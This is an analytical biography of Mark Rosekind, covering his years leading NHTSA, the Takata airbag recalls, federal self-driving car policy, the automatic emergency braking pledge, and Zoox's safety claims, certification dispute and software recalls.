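# Mark Rosekind: from head of US road safety regulation to safety chief at Zoox

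## Rosekind's career and how the United States regulates car safety

Mark Rosekind is an American safety scientist who led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets and enforces vehicle safety standards, from December 2014 to January 2017. From April 2017 to 2022 he was chief safety innovation officer at Zoox, a California start-up developing a robotaxi, a driverless vehicle that carries passengers on request. He trained in psychology and worked mostly on fatigue in aviation, rail and trucking before moving to car safety late in his career.

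His move to Zoox drew attention mainly because of its timing. About seven months earlier, NHTSA under Rosekind had issued the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, its guidance for companies building self-driving cars, such as Zoox. A Reuters report, published by Fortune as *This Secretive Self-Driving Car Startup Has Hired Obama's Top Safety Regulator* (2017), treated the hire as a sign of how much regulation would matter to the new industry and listed similar hires. General Motors had hired NHTSA's chief counsel, Paul Hemmersbaugh, in January; his résumé describes him as the policy's principal author. Alphabet, the parent of Google and the self-driving company Waymo, had hired several former senior NHTSA officials. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog condemned Rosekind's appointment the day after Zoox announced it.

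### From sleep research to NHTSA

Rosekind got into fatigue research through an undergraduate course. At Stanford in the 1970s he took "Sleep and Dreams" with William Dement, one of the discoverers of rapid-eye-movement sleep, and after graduating he ran sleep studies under Dement for three years, as he recalled in the Association for Psychological Science's *Awake at the Wheel*. He earned a doctorate at Yale, held a fellowship at Brown, and then spent seven years at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, where he directed the Fatigue Countermeasures Program. In 1998, according to a profile in the trade magazine Sleep Review, he and a NASA colleague founded Alertness Solutions, a consultancy that advised transport, healthcare and energy businesses on the risks of tired staff. He worked for these heavily regulated industries before he held any post overseeing one.

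In 2010 President Obama appointed Rosekind to the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent federal body that investigates transport accidents. The board establishes causes and issues recommendations, but it cannot write safety rules or order recalls. Rosekind went to the scene of seven major accidents and took part in almost 50 board meetings on accidents, according to NHTSA's biography, *Mark R. Rosekind, Ph.D* (2016).

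Obama nominated him to run NHTSA on 19 November 2014, and the Senate confirmed him on 16 December, according to Safety+Health's *Senate confirms Rosekind to lead NHTSA*. The agency had gone a year without a permanent head, and in that time complaints about cars had risen from about 45,000 to almost 80,000. Its budget of $830 million had not grown since 2009, and it had missed clues to faulty ignition switches in General Motors cars. In his written answers to Senator John Thune, *Questions for the Record* (2014), Rosekind repeated a promise to bring the principles of "independence, transparency, and accuracy" from the accident board to NHTSA.

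Published sources disagree on some dates in Rosekind's career. NHTSA's biography dates his oath of office to 22 December 2014, and Sleep Review dates it a day later. The disagreement over when his term ended matters more. The trade publisher Gardner Business Media put it in 2016, but the Associated Press reporter Tom Krisher interviewed him in 2017 for *Ex-Road Safety Chief Worries Agency Won't Be Trump Priority*, when he was due to leave "on Friday" and the Trump administration had not yet taken office, so his term must have ended in January 2017. The Center for Automotive Research's *Dr. Mark Rosekind* describes him as still at Zoox, but two later biographies, the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's *Mark R. Rosekind, Ph.D* and the conference page *Meet Our Keynote Speakers*, date his time there from 2017 to 2022.

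For the last two of those years he also held a policy post at the Johns Hopkins school of public health. Since leaving Zoox he has worked as a strategic adviser and board director for several organisations, including the National Sleep Foundation (2025), whose board he rejoined on 1 July 2025.

### What NHTSA can do

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act authorizes NHTSA to write the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which are binding rules on the equipment and crash performance of new vehicles. By 2020 there were more than 60 of them. Each standard must be objective, meaning that measurements rather than an inspector's opinion determine whether a car passes. For example, the occupant protection standard limits how far a belted test dummy's chest may compress in a crash at up to 35 miles an hour. Unless it has an exemption, a manufacturer may not sell a car that fails any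 applicable standard.

NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale, though. Under the US system of self-certification, the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets the standards and attaches a label saying so. It does not have to run the official tests. NHTSA (2020) explained that a company can use simulation or engineering analysis instead, provided it has exercised "reasonable care".

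NHTSA tests cars after they reach dealers. Each year its compliance office buys a sample of new cars and sends them to contract laboratories, a programme it has run since 1968. NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* describes what happens after a failed test. The manufacturer may examine the car and question the laboratory staff, while the agency's engineers decide whether the evidence warrants a full investigation. If it does and the manufacturer does not announce a recall, the case can go to a public hearing and then to the administrator for a final decision.

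A car can meet every standard and still be dangerous, so NHTSA has a separate power to act on safety defects. Its staff look for patterns in owners' complaints and crash data, and investigate when they find one. If they establish a defect, the manufacturer usually recalls the car, notifying owners and repairing the fault free of charge. NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer will not act.

This power is strong, but it tends to be used late. When Krisher asked Rosekind in his exit interview about confusing new gear shifters that had let parked cars roll over people, Rosekind said that regulation had been reactive for 50 years, and that "reactive means you've got to wait until somebody gets hurt or killed". He described premarket approval, in which the government would check a design before sale, as "sometimes where regulation needs to go". NHTSA has no such system for cars.

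NHTSA can also exempt a limited number of vehicles that do not meet every standard. The federal statute in the U.S. Code, *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2010), distinguishes general exemptions from special ones. A general exemption can make commercial use possible. The applicant must satisfy one of four grounds, such as showing that the standards would prevent the sale of a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. NHTSA must also find that the exemption serves the public interest, and it may attach conditions. Special exemptions cover narrower purposes such as demonstrations.

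### A car with no place for a driver

The people who drafted these standards assumed that someone would be sitting behind a steering wheel. In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA how the standards applied to a car with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. Google considered these parts unnecessary and argued that passengers who could reach them might override the computer and make the ride less safe.

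NHTSA (2016) replied in February, while Rosekind was in charge. The regulations define a driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system". Nobody in Google's car would fit that description, so the agency agreed to treat the self-driving system as the driver. It also confirmed that no standard expressly requires a steering wheel.

That solved only part of the problem. The braking standard requires that a "foot control" activate the brakes, and NHTSA pointed out that the self-driving system has neither feet nor hands. Another standard requires a headlamp switch that the driver can work with a simple movement of the hand or foot. NHTSA could use a letter to clarify an ambiguous word, but not to contradict the plain text of its rules. To get past these requirements, Google would need new rules, which take years, or an exemption in the meantime.

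A car without a steering wheel also could not undergo NHTSA's test of electronic stability control, the system that brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, because the test uses a machine that turns the steering wheel in a precise pattern. In 2016 the agency held that a manufacturer could not certify a car if NHTSA had no means of verifying compliance. In December 2020, nearly four years after Rosekind left, NHTSA took a softer line with the self-driving industry and withdrew that part of the letter, which it now considered too restrictive and bad for innovation. A company could then certify the stability control of such a car by other evidence, such as simulation. It still could not certify a car without a brake pedal, because the rules require the pedal itself and don't just use it in a test.

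Zoox ran into the same rules when it certified its own vehicle and NHTSA disagreed. In June 2025 Zoox applied for a special exemption to run demonstrations, which NHTSA granted that August. A general exemption followed on 31 July 2026. According to NHTSA (2026), it lasts two years and covers parts of eight standards: windscreen defrosting, windscreen wiping, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, interior impact, glazing and crash protection. Several of these exist mainly so that a person can see out. The exemption is limited to 2,500 vehicles a year, the number Zoox requested in its application, published by NHTSA as *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026).

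The more serious gap is that the standards cover the brake pedal in detail but not the software that replaces the driver. *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (Axios, 2026) cites a passage of the Zoox decision in which NHTSA acknowledged this. The agency wrote that there are "no performance requirements" for such software, and that it had no authority to demand a higher level of safety performance when deciding on an exemption. It can still supervise an exempted fleet through the conditions it attaches, and in Zoox's case it will issue operating authorisations that may expand as the technology matures. For a driverless car that needs no exemption, NHTSA's main remaining power is its power over defects.

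Both gaps may close. In *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million project towards the first performance standards for automated vehicles. It is also rewriting the older standards, and expects that individual exemptions may then no longer be necessary.

### Takata and the enforcement record

Rosekind's best-known use of the defect power involved airbags made by the Japanese supplier Takata. The inflators contained ammonium nitrate, a propellant that breaks down over years of heat and humidity and then burns too fast. In the worst cases, inflators exploded and sent shrapnel through the airbag at the people in the car. By May 2016, investigators had linked the fault to ten deaths in the United States.

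The recall grew in stages. In May 2015 Takata agreed to a consent order, a binding settlement with the agency, and NHTSA (2015) estimated that the company's filings would roughly double the number of affected vehicles to nearly 34 million. That estimate proved too high. A year later the recall, already the largest in American history, stood at about 28.8 million inflators.

In May 2016, NHTSA added another 35 to 40 million inflators to the recall. The amended order covered every Takata inflator that used the propellant without a drying agent, according to NHTSA's *Takata Recall Expansion*. The agency scheduled the recalls through December 2019, starting with older cars and moving fastest in hot, humid states such as Florida. Takata had until the end of 2019 to prove that its inflators with a drying agent were safe, or NHTSA could order their recall too.

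Some senators thought this was not enough. In a letter to NHTSA published by the Office of Senator Markey, they objected to "repeated stopgap partial measures" and wrote that after one round of recalls, as many as 50 million airbags might remain in cars whose owners had no way of knowing about them. Rosekind conceded part of the point in CBS News' *Biggest air bag recall in U.S. history gets massively bigger*, saying of the repairs already under way, "We are absolutely not satisfied with current completion rates." He was still waiting for a replacement inflator for one of his own cars when he left office.

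Krisher wrote that over the two years Rosekind had sometimes cooperated with the industry and sometimes imposed heavy fines on carmakers. Sean Kane, a safety researcher and frequent critic of NHTSA, told Krisher that the agency had gone from being cosy with manufacturers to more of a "cop on the beat". Such a judgement from a frequent critic makes it hard to argue that Rosekind was generally soft on industry. But he relied more on agreement when dealing with technology that was still emerging. He secured a deal with carmakers to make automatic emergency braking standard on new cars, and the policy on self-driving cars was voluntary. Takata was a supplier whose product had already killed people, so that case is weaker evidence of how hard he would have pressed an industry with no such record of harm.

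### Zoox and the appointment

Tim Kentley-Klay, an Australian designer, and Jesse Levinson, who had worked on self-driving technology at Stanford, founded Zoox in 2014. Three years later, outsiders still knew little about it. The Detroit Bureau, a car-industry news site, called it "under-the-radar" and said it was in Palo Alto, while Gardner Business Media said it was in Menlo Park.

Zoox had, however, made its broad plan public: it meant to run fleets of self-driving vehicles in cities, and to develop both the hardware and the software. In a later letter to NHTSA, *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox said that it develops the vehicle, the driving system and the ride service together, owns the fleet, and sells no cars to anyone else. A company that fits sensors to an ordinary car keeps the steering wheel and pedals, and so avoids most of the trouble with the standards.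 Zoox was designing a vehicle from scratch, and the one it unveiled in December 2020 had no steering wheel or pedals. Such a company had an obvious use for Rosekind, who had just spent two years running NHTSA when it hired him.

Zoox said that Rosekind would lead its efforts to "safely develop, test, and deploy autonomous vehicles". The announcement, which AutoConnectedCar published as *Gadzooks, Rosekind Hired by Zoox* (2017), credited him with championing self-driving technology at NHTSA and with working with government and industry to "craft and release" the federal policy. His critics held his part in that policy against him. In his own statement, Rosekind praised Zoox's "integrated, full-system approach to transforming mobility", which he called unique in the field.

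Zoox was a venture-funded start-up when Rosekind joined. In June 2020 Amazon agreed to buy it for more than $1.2 billion, and he stayed on for about two years under the new owner.

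## His case for deploying self-driving cars before they are perfect

On 20 July 2016, two months before NHTSA issued the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, Rosekind told a symposium in San Francisco why the agency wanted self-driving cars on the road quickly. According to the transcript, NHTSA's *Remarks* (2016), he began with an early estimate that 35,200 people had died on American roads in 2015. (The final count was 35,092.) He also said that 94% of crashes could be "tied back to a human choice or error", such as drinking, speeding or falling asleep at the wheel. If technology could account for all of these, he reasoned, it might prevent or mitigate 19 of every 20 crashes.

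Rosekind also argued that so many people were already dying on the roads that regulators could not "stand idly by while we wait for the perfect". Imperfect but better cars could save people who would otherwise die during the wait. He also expected self-driving cars to improve faster than human drivers. Every new driver repeats mistakes that thousands have made before, whereas engineers can analyse one car's failure and apply the lesson to the whole fleet, or even share it with other companies.

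Rosekind opposed deploying cars that were only as safe as human drivers, because "equivalency is not good enough". He wanted them to be much safer, but left open whether that meant two, five or ten times. He also didn't know what to count. He asked whether it is a crash or a life saved if a self-driving car brakes hard for a child and the car behind taps its bumper. For a year he had been challenging manufacturers, safety advocates and academics to come up with better measures.

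### Where the 94% comes from

The 94% comes from a NHTSA survey of crashes between 2005 and 2007. Researchers went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes and normally recorded one "critical reason" for each, the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. They assigned it to a driver in an estimated 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in another 2%, and could not determine it in the rest.

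The statistician Santokh Singh, who wrote up the results in NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015), warned that the critical reason was often only the last failure in a chain and was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". If a driver took a wet bend too fast on a road wide and straight enough to invite speeding, the researchers would probably have recorded the driver's speed as the critical reason, although a different road layout might also have prevented the crash. They also inspected the vehicles only from the outside, so they could miss faults in the steering or the engine. NHTSA's 2018 edition added that the survey left out crashes between midnight and 6 a.m. and those too minor for anyone to send an ambulance.

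Rosekind's phrase "tied back to" was fairly close to the study, but his inference went well beyond it. Getting from 94% to 19 in 20 requires assuming that the crashes would not have happened without the driver's error and that the machine makes no errors of its own.

Others dropped his caution. At a Senate hearing in November 2016 where Rosekind testified, Senator Susan Collins attributed 94% of crashes to driver error, and Senator Jack Reed attributed 94% of deaths to it, a share the survey had not measured. Deborah Hersman, president of the National Safety Council, a safety charity, pointed out at the hearing that the US death rate was more than double that of other high-income countries, and that a lack of automated vehicles was not the reason. By her figures, 10,000 lives would be saved if nobody drove drunk, and 3,000 to 5,000 a year if everyone wore a seat belt (Senate Appropriations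 Committee, *The Automated and Self-Driving Vehicle Revolution*, hearing transcript, 2016).

In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, on which Rosekind had once sat, attacked the figure. NHTSA's website still stated, in a section on the promise of automated vehicles, that 94% of serious crashes "are due to human error". According to TTNews' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, Homendy called this "dangerous" because it relieved everybody else, including the Department of Transportation, of responsibility for safety. NHTSA promised to change the wording.

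Rosekind, by then at Zoox, addressed the criticism that year in a podcast interview with Ed Bernardon, *Zoox's Journey to Safety with Mark R. Rosekind*. He acknowledged that people were "screaming about this statistic" and reworded it as the "last cause" of a crash. He then praised the approach Sweden pioneered, which accepts that drivers make mistakes and uses road design and lower speeds to stop those mistakes from killing anyone. That position is much closer to Homendy's than to the one in his speech. It also makes automation look less like the only remedy, since he said Sweden had halved its road deaths this way.

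The other assumption, that the machine makes no errors, is harder to defend. If a self-driving fleet avoided the 94 in every 100 crashes where the last event beforehand is a driver's mistake, but its software caused 40 new ones, it would have 46 crashes where human drivers had 100. That would be a big improvement, but far from preventing 19 in 20 crashes. Software can also make the same kinds of mistake as people. Recognition errors, such as inattention or not looking properly, were the most common driver errors in the survey, at about 41%. Earlier in 2016, a man had died in Florida in a Tesla running Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver supervises. Critics blamed the system for failing to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky, which would have been a recognition error in a human driver.

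### How safe is safe enough

None of this defeats Rosekind's case, because self-driving cars don't have to prevent 19 in 20 crashes to be worth having. The number of lives they save depends on how much safer they are than human drivers and how many miles they cover. Suppose every mile carries the same risk and self-driving cars cover 10% of all miles. Based on the 2015 estimate, 3,520 people would have died on those miles with human drivers. Cars twice as safe would prevent 1,760 of those deaths, or 5% of the national total. Cars ten times as safe would prevent 3,168, or 9%.

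If cars that are only twice as safe covered 20% of miles instead, they would avoid 3,520 deaths, more than the much safer cars did on 10%. So it can be worth deploying a good system widely before perfecting it, as Rosekind argued. But this calculation assumes equal risk, and companies choose where their cars drive. A fleet that keeps to slow city streets will save fewer lives per mile than one that replaces drunk drivers on rural roads at night.

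His limit also makes sense, because the national crash rate includes crashes caused by drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers. A car that only matched that rate would be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver.

It is hard to show that a car has passed any such limit. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2015 Data* (2020) gives 1.12 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or about one every 89 million miles. A small test fleet could go years without a death and still be less safe than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a company would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of injuries and deaths. Even on aggressive assumptions, the fleets of the time would have taken tens or hundreds of years to drive that far. Test driving alone therefore could not show whether the cars had passed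 the limit before they went on sale.

When Bernardon asked him in 2022 how safe is safe enough, Rosekind said that nobody had answered this for ordinary cars in 100 years. He thought it "kind of naive" to suppose that the right metrics, methods or data existed for a new technology. He had at least ruled out equivalence as a regulator, but now that he was an executive whose company would have to meet any threshold, he gave no minimum. This one interview doesn't prove that he had changed his mind. He promised that data would show the public that the cars were safe, but without a threshold it is hard to see what data could show that they were not. Zoox set a safety target in 2026, after he had left.

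### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

Rosekind had asked in his speech how many lives might be lost while regulators waited. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, tried to answer that question with a model. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) quotes the speech and describes two of the 500 possible futures they examined.

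In the early-deployment scenario, consumers can buy self-driving cars from 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80% of miles driven. In the late-deployment scenario, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, and the cars account for 80% of miles after 30 years. By 2070, early deployment has saved an estimated 1.1 million lives, compared with 580,000 for late deployment.

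The results were similar in most of the other futures. RAND's full report compared releasing the cars when they were 10% better than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% better. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths. At best it made little difference, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

These estimates were conditional, and their timetable soon proved wrong because nobody could buy such a car in 2020. The result also depends on the assumption that cars get safer by driving more miles on public roads. If developers can get much of that improvement from simulation and supervised testing, waiting would lead to fewer additional deaths. Kalra herself thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because one bad crash could set off a backlash that stopped the industry.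 RAND disclosed that her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, and said he had no influence on the work.

The model supports Rosekind's claim that delay can be harmful, but it also supports deploying cars at a lower safety standard than his. A car 10% safer than the average driver is hardly "much safer", and even his lowest suggestion, twice as safe, would mean halving the risk.

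### Guidance instead of rules

NHTSA could have started writing a binding minimum standard, but Rosekind thought this would take too long. He said in the speech that a recent rule on improved airbags had taken six years, one on rear-view cameras eight, and one on electronic stability control ten. Carmakers could now change a car overnight with a software update, so he expected any rule written in 2016 to be "woefully irrelevant" by the time it took effect. He did promise that regulations on self-driving cars would come eventually.

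Eight days later, four safety advocates wrote to him to object: Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA; Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety; and Carmen Balber and John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog. They asked for the data behind his 19 in 20 figure and called his choice between acting and waiting for perfection a "false dichotomy", arguing that nobody was demanding perfection. They wanted to know why NHTSA was letting companies put dangerous technology on the road without a minimum standard. They thought that after the Florida crash he should have pressed Tesla to make drivers keep their hands on the wheel, or at least to rename Autopilot until the investigation was over. They also wanted thorough testing, enforceable standards and a pledge that he would not take a job in the industry.

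The advocates were right on the logic. A minimum standard can be far below perfection, so the harm done by waiting for perfection is no argument against having one. Rosekind's point about slow rulemaking is better, but NHTSA does not approve cars before sale, so a company whose car met the existing standards could have kept selling it while the agency worked on a new one. He also worried that a rule would lock in requirements for a technology that engineers did not yet understand well. That was reasonable in 2016, given that he could not even say what the rule should measure, but it did not explain why NHTSA should do so little about Autopilot, which customers already had. Rosekind had declined to comment on the crash in his speech because the investigation was still open.

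The Federal Automated Vehicles Policy followed in September. In his Senate testimony, *DOT and NHTSA's Efforts to Accelerate the Safe Deployment of Automated Vehicle Technologies* (2016), Rosekind described its four parts:

- guidance for companies on the performance of their vehicles
- a model policy for the states, meant to avoid 50 different sets of rules
- an account of how NHTSA would use its existing powers, with faster answers to companies' simpler requests (60 days to interpret a standard, six months to decide on an exemption)
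- a list of 12 powers and resources that NHTSA might need in future, including approval before sale and authority to act on imminent hazards

The first part contained a 15-point safety assessment. Each company would send NHTSA a letter explaining, for example, where and when its system was designed to drive, what the car would do if the system failed, how it would communicate with people and how the company would protect it from hackers. The policy did not prescribe how to deal with any of the points, which Rosekind presented as a strength because different companies would try different solutions. It also meant there was no score or pass mark. NHTSA could learn from a letter how a company thought about safety, but it had no agreed test for checking whether the car was safe.

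He intended the policy to be the first of many versions, with a review every year. The Trump administration issued new guidelines in 2017 and kept them voluntary, which Kalra thought might reflect uncertainty about what standards to apply and how to test them. The assessment letter became the voluntary safety self-assessment, which companies may choose to publish. The binding rules Rosekind promised have taken longer. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. That would remove an obstacle to selling them, but ten years after the speech there was still no federal standard for how well the software must drive.

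### The test case of automatic emergency braking

Rosekind applied his preference for agreement over rules to a simpler technology, automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a car is about to hit something and the driver has not reacted. In January 2016 Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Claybrook petitioned NHTSA to make it compulsory. In March the agency announced a voluntary commitment instead. Twenty carmakers, with more than 99% of the US market, promised to fit the system to at least 95% of their light vehicles by the production year that began in September 2022, and to heavier ones three years later. NHTSA said this would be three years faster than a rule.

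In a letter to Rosekind that May, published by the Center for Auto Safety (2016), the petitioners pointed out that nobody could enforce the promise and that a carmaker whose system failed would not have to recall anything. They also disputed the claim about speed, since Anthony Foxx, the transportation secretary, had put rulemaking at three to four years. They thought the performance target was weak, too. Automotive Fleet's *Automakers Fulfill Autobrake Pledge for Light-Duty Vehicles* reports that a system passed if it cut the car's speed by 10 miles an hour in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 miles an hour, or by 5 in both. Some Hondas on sale in 2016 could already stop from 40 miles an hour without hitting a stationary car.

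The carmakers kept the promise. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, had helped to negotiate it and tracked the results. Late in 2020, five of the 20 companies were still equipping less than half of their vehicles with automatic emergency braking (IIHS, *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule*, 2020). Three years later, all 20 had met the target for light vehicles (IIHS, *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles*, 2023). Stellantis met the target for heavier vehicles in time for the 2026 deadline. IIHS had earlier forecast that the commitment would prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025 (*Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal*). In the 2022 podcast, Rosekind cited the commitment as a success that had not needed regulation.

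In November 2021, Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to write a binding rule, which NHTSA issued in May 2024. According to Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, its main requirements are that a car avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and start braking for an imminent collision with another vehicle at up to 90. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. It had earlier estimated that a basic system that slowed a car from 25 to 10 miles an hour would save 38 to 63. The two estimates come from different studies, 12 years apart, but they suggest how much performance the carmakers had left out of their promise.

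The original deadline was September 2029. The carmakers' trade group sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold while the new Trump administration reviewed the rule. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the deadline to September 2031. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, found the delay "particularly confounding" because the department was also hurrying along self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking.

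Rosekind was right that a voluntary agreement would be faster than a rule. The agreement put basic automatic braking in nearly every new light vehicle in about seven years, whereas almost ten years will have passed between Congress's order and full compliance if the delay goes through. The agreement was also weaker, as the advocates had said it would be, and NHTSA might have had a strong rule sooner if it had started on one in 2016. But the case for Rosekind's voluntary approach is stronger for braking than for self-driving cars. Carmakers already had working automatic braking systems to install in 2016, and NHTSA and the insurers could specify a speed test, count the equipped cars and see which companies were behind. They had nothing comparable to count under the 15-point assessment for self-driving cars.

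## What he did at Zoox, and how its safety claims have fared

In December 2018, about 20 months after Rosekind joined, Zoox sent his old agency a voluntary safety self-assessment that he had co-written. According to Bloomberg Law's *Self-Driving Startup Zoox Inc. Sends Safety Report to Regulator* (2018), the company was planning to launch a robotaxi service in 2020, and Rosekind promised an updated report closer to the launch.

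The scheme developed from the 15-point assessment in his policy at NHTSA. By then it was a list of 12 safety elements, which Waymo (2017) had already addressed in its safety report. Rosekind therefore helped Zoox answer questions he had helped to set as a regulator. The scheme had no pass mark, so filing the report gave Zoox no permission, and the filing is not evidence that NHTSA thought the cars were safe.

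The 2018 report was mostly about testing. Zoox used Toyota Highlander hybrids as test cars while it developed its own vehicle. Engineers tested the software in simulation and on a laboratory rig, then on closed tracks and private roads, and finally on public roads under human supervision.

Rosekind also helped launch Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE) in early 2019. In Velodyne Lidar's *An Interview with Mark Rosekind, Chief Safety Innovation Officer at Zoox*, he described it as a coalition of self-driving companies, nonprofits and academic institutions that would inform the public, policymakers and the media about automated vehicles "and their potential". Some members stood to profit from public acceptance of the vehicles, so PAVE's work was partly promotional.

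It is harder to tell how much he influenced the vehicle itself. Zoox had been developing it for about three years when he arrived, and the company's second safety report does not attribute any particular feature to him.

### "Prevent and Protect"

That second report, published by Zoox (2021) while Rosekind was still there, opens with letters from the company's leaders. In his letter, Rosekind extended his old complaint about reactive regulation to car safety in general, writing that people had waited for crashes and deaths for over 100 years. Proactive safety means finding hazards and dealing with them before anyone gets hurt. He also repeated the 94% figure, this time writing that human choice or error had "caused" the crashes.

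Zoox called its version of proactive safety "Prevent and Protect". It tried to prevent crashes by analysing possible failures and designing the vehicle to cope with them, and it relied on airbags, seat belts and the vehicle's structure to protect people if a crash happened.

Zoox modeled its approach to prevention on aviation, the industry in which Rosekind had studied fatigue at NASA. Airliners have backup systems so that one fault does not bring down the plane, and Zoox claimed to be the first company to apply "aviation levels of safety" to car design. But an airliner's manufacturer also needs government approval before the plane can carry passengers. US law does not require this outside check for cars, and Zoox adopted the engineering principle without it.

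A fail-safe vehicle stops without causing harm when something breaks. A fail-operational one uses a backup to keep going. Zoox wanted its vehicle to be fail-operational as far as possible, and planned for these failures:

| What fails | What the vehicle should do |
|---|---|
| One high-voltage battery | Disconnect it and run on the other |
| One of the two drivetrains | Drive with the other, using either battery |
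| Steering at one end | Steer with the wheels at the other end |
| One of the two brake controllers | Brake with the other; a separate electronic parking brake is the third backup |
| Both high-voltage batteries | Use two 12-volt packs to pull over, turn on the hazard lights and open the doors |
| A sensor | Clean it, drive in one direction only, slow down or stop |

Two control units constantly check each other for faults. Each has its own power supply and can manage the steering and speed alone.

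Carmakers concentrate on protecting the driver and front passenger because people use those seats most. Zoox's vehicle has four seats facing inwards and can travel in either direction, so no seat is always at the front. The company therefore aimed for the equivalent of a five-star NHTSA crash-test rating at every seat. It designed airbags that drop from the ceiling. The vehicle will not set off until seat sensors, buckle switches and an infrared camera confirm that everyone is wearing a seat belt properly.

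These were mostly aims. Zoox wrote that eliminating single points of failure was a "design objective" and that it "intended" to provide five-star protection. It gave no crash-test scores, stopping distances or failure rates. It did claim that the vehicle stayed within a few centimetres of its planned path, but gave no test results to support this.

Backup hardware also doesn't correct bad decisions by the software. If the software doesn't command the car to brake, two working brake controllers won't help. Zoox left the driving software for future reports, along with the system for detecting and responding to emergency vehicles.

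### The self-certification dispute

In July 2022 Zoox announced it had certified its vehicle as meeting every applicable federal standard. Rosekind left that year, but his biographies don't give the month, so it is unclear whether he was still there or had any part in the decision. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the dispute that followed, and the later events in this section all happened after he left.

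NHTSA doubted the certification because pictures of the vehicle suggested that it broke some of the rules. In September 2022 the agency ordered Zoox to explain itself, and in March 2023 it opened a formal inquiry. Its staff inspected two vehicles and in December 2024 reported "multiple apparent noncompliances". NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the inquiry, called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying the vehicle itself instead of seeking an exemption.

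Zoox and NHTSA disagreed about whether a car that no human drives still needs equipment for a human driver. NHTSA thought the standards required hand and foot controls, windscreen wipers and mirrors. In its June 2025 request for an exemption, Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicle in good faith, under a "reasonable and logical reading" of the rules. It pointed out that NHTSA had already accepted that a driver's seat and at least some manual controls were unnecessary.

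Zoox had a point about the steering wheel, since no standard expressly required one. But NHTSA had the better case on the brakes, at least. Its 2016 letter to Google, sent while Rosekind led the agency, had held that the brakes needed a foot control. Six years later Zoox, which had since hired Rosekind, certified a car without a brake pedal.

The agency granted a demonstration exemption on 4 August 2025 and closed the inquiry the same day, without a final ruling on whether the certification had been valid. Zoox had to remove or cover every statement that the vehicle met all the standards, and it stopped running certain 2023 models on public roads. This is weak evidence of how well the vehicle drove, since a computer with cameras does not need a rear-view mirror.

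### The Las Vegas fire scene

The driving software caused more practical trouble, and Zoox filed four software recalls in 2025. In the first, in March, Zoox (2025) wrote that its preliminary view had been that neither of the two issues was a defect, and that it was filing partly "in light of NHTSA's position". On 1 May it recalled the software in 270 vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, 2025). It filed another recall that month because a stopped vehicle might start moving again while no longer detecting a person lying beside it (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, 2025). It filed the December recall because vehicles were crossing lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*, 2025).

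On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into an active fire scene in Las Vegas, but no one was hurt. Heavy smoke obscured the scene, and nobody had yet put out traffic cones, according to the account Zoox filed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The robotaxi braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote worker.

Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis after concluding that their software might not detect heavy smoke. It had notified NHTSA five days after the incident, and it installed new software across the fleet by 15 July. A week before the recall, the top US car safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other first responders, as Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reported.

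The demonstration exemption prohibited driving in heavy smoke. However, NHTSA (2025) allowed a vehicle to depart briefly from the conditions when it needed to react safely to something sudden, so it is debatable whether Zoox broke them. Either way, the prohibition could work only if the vehicle or the remote staff recognised the smoke in time.

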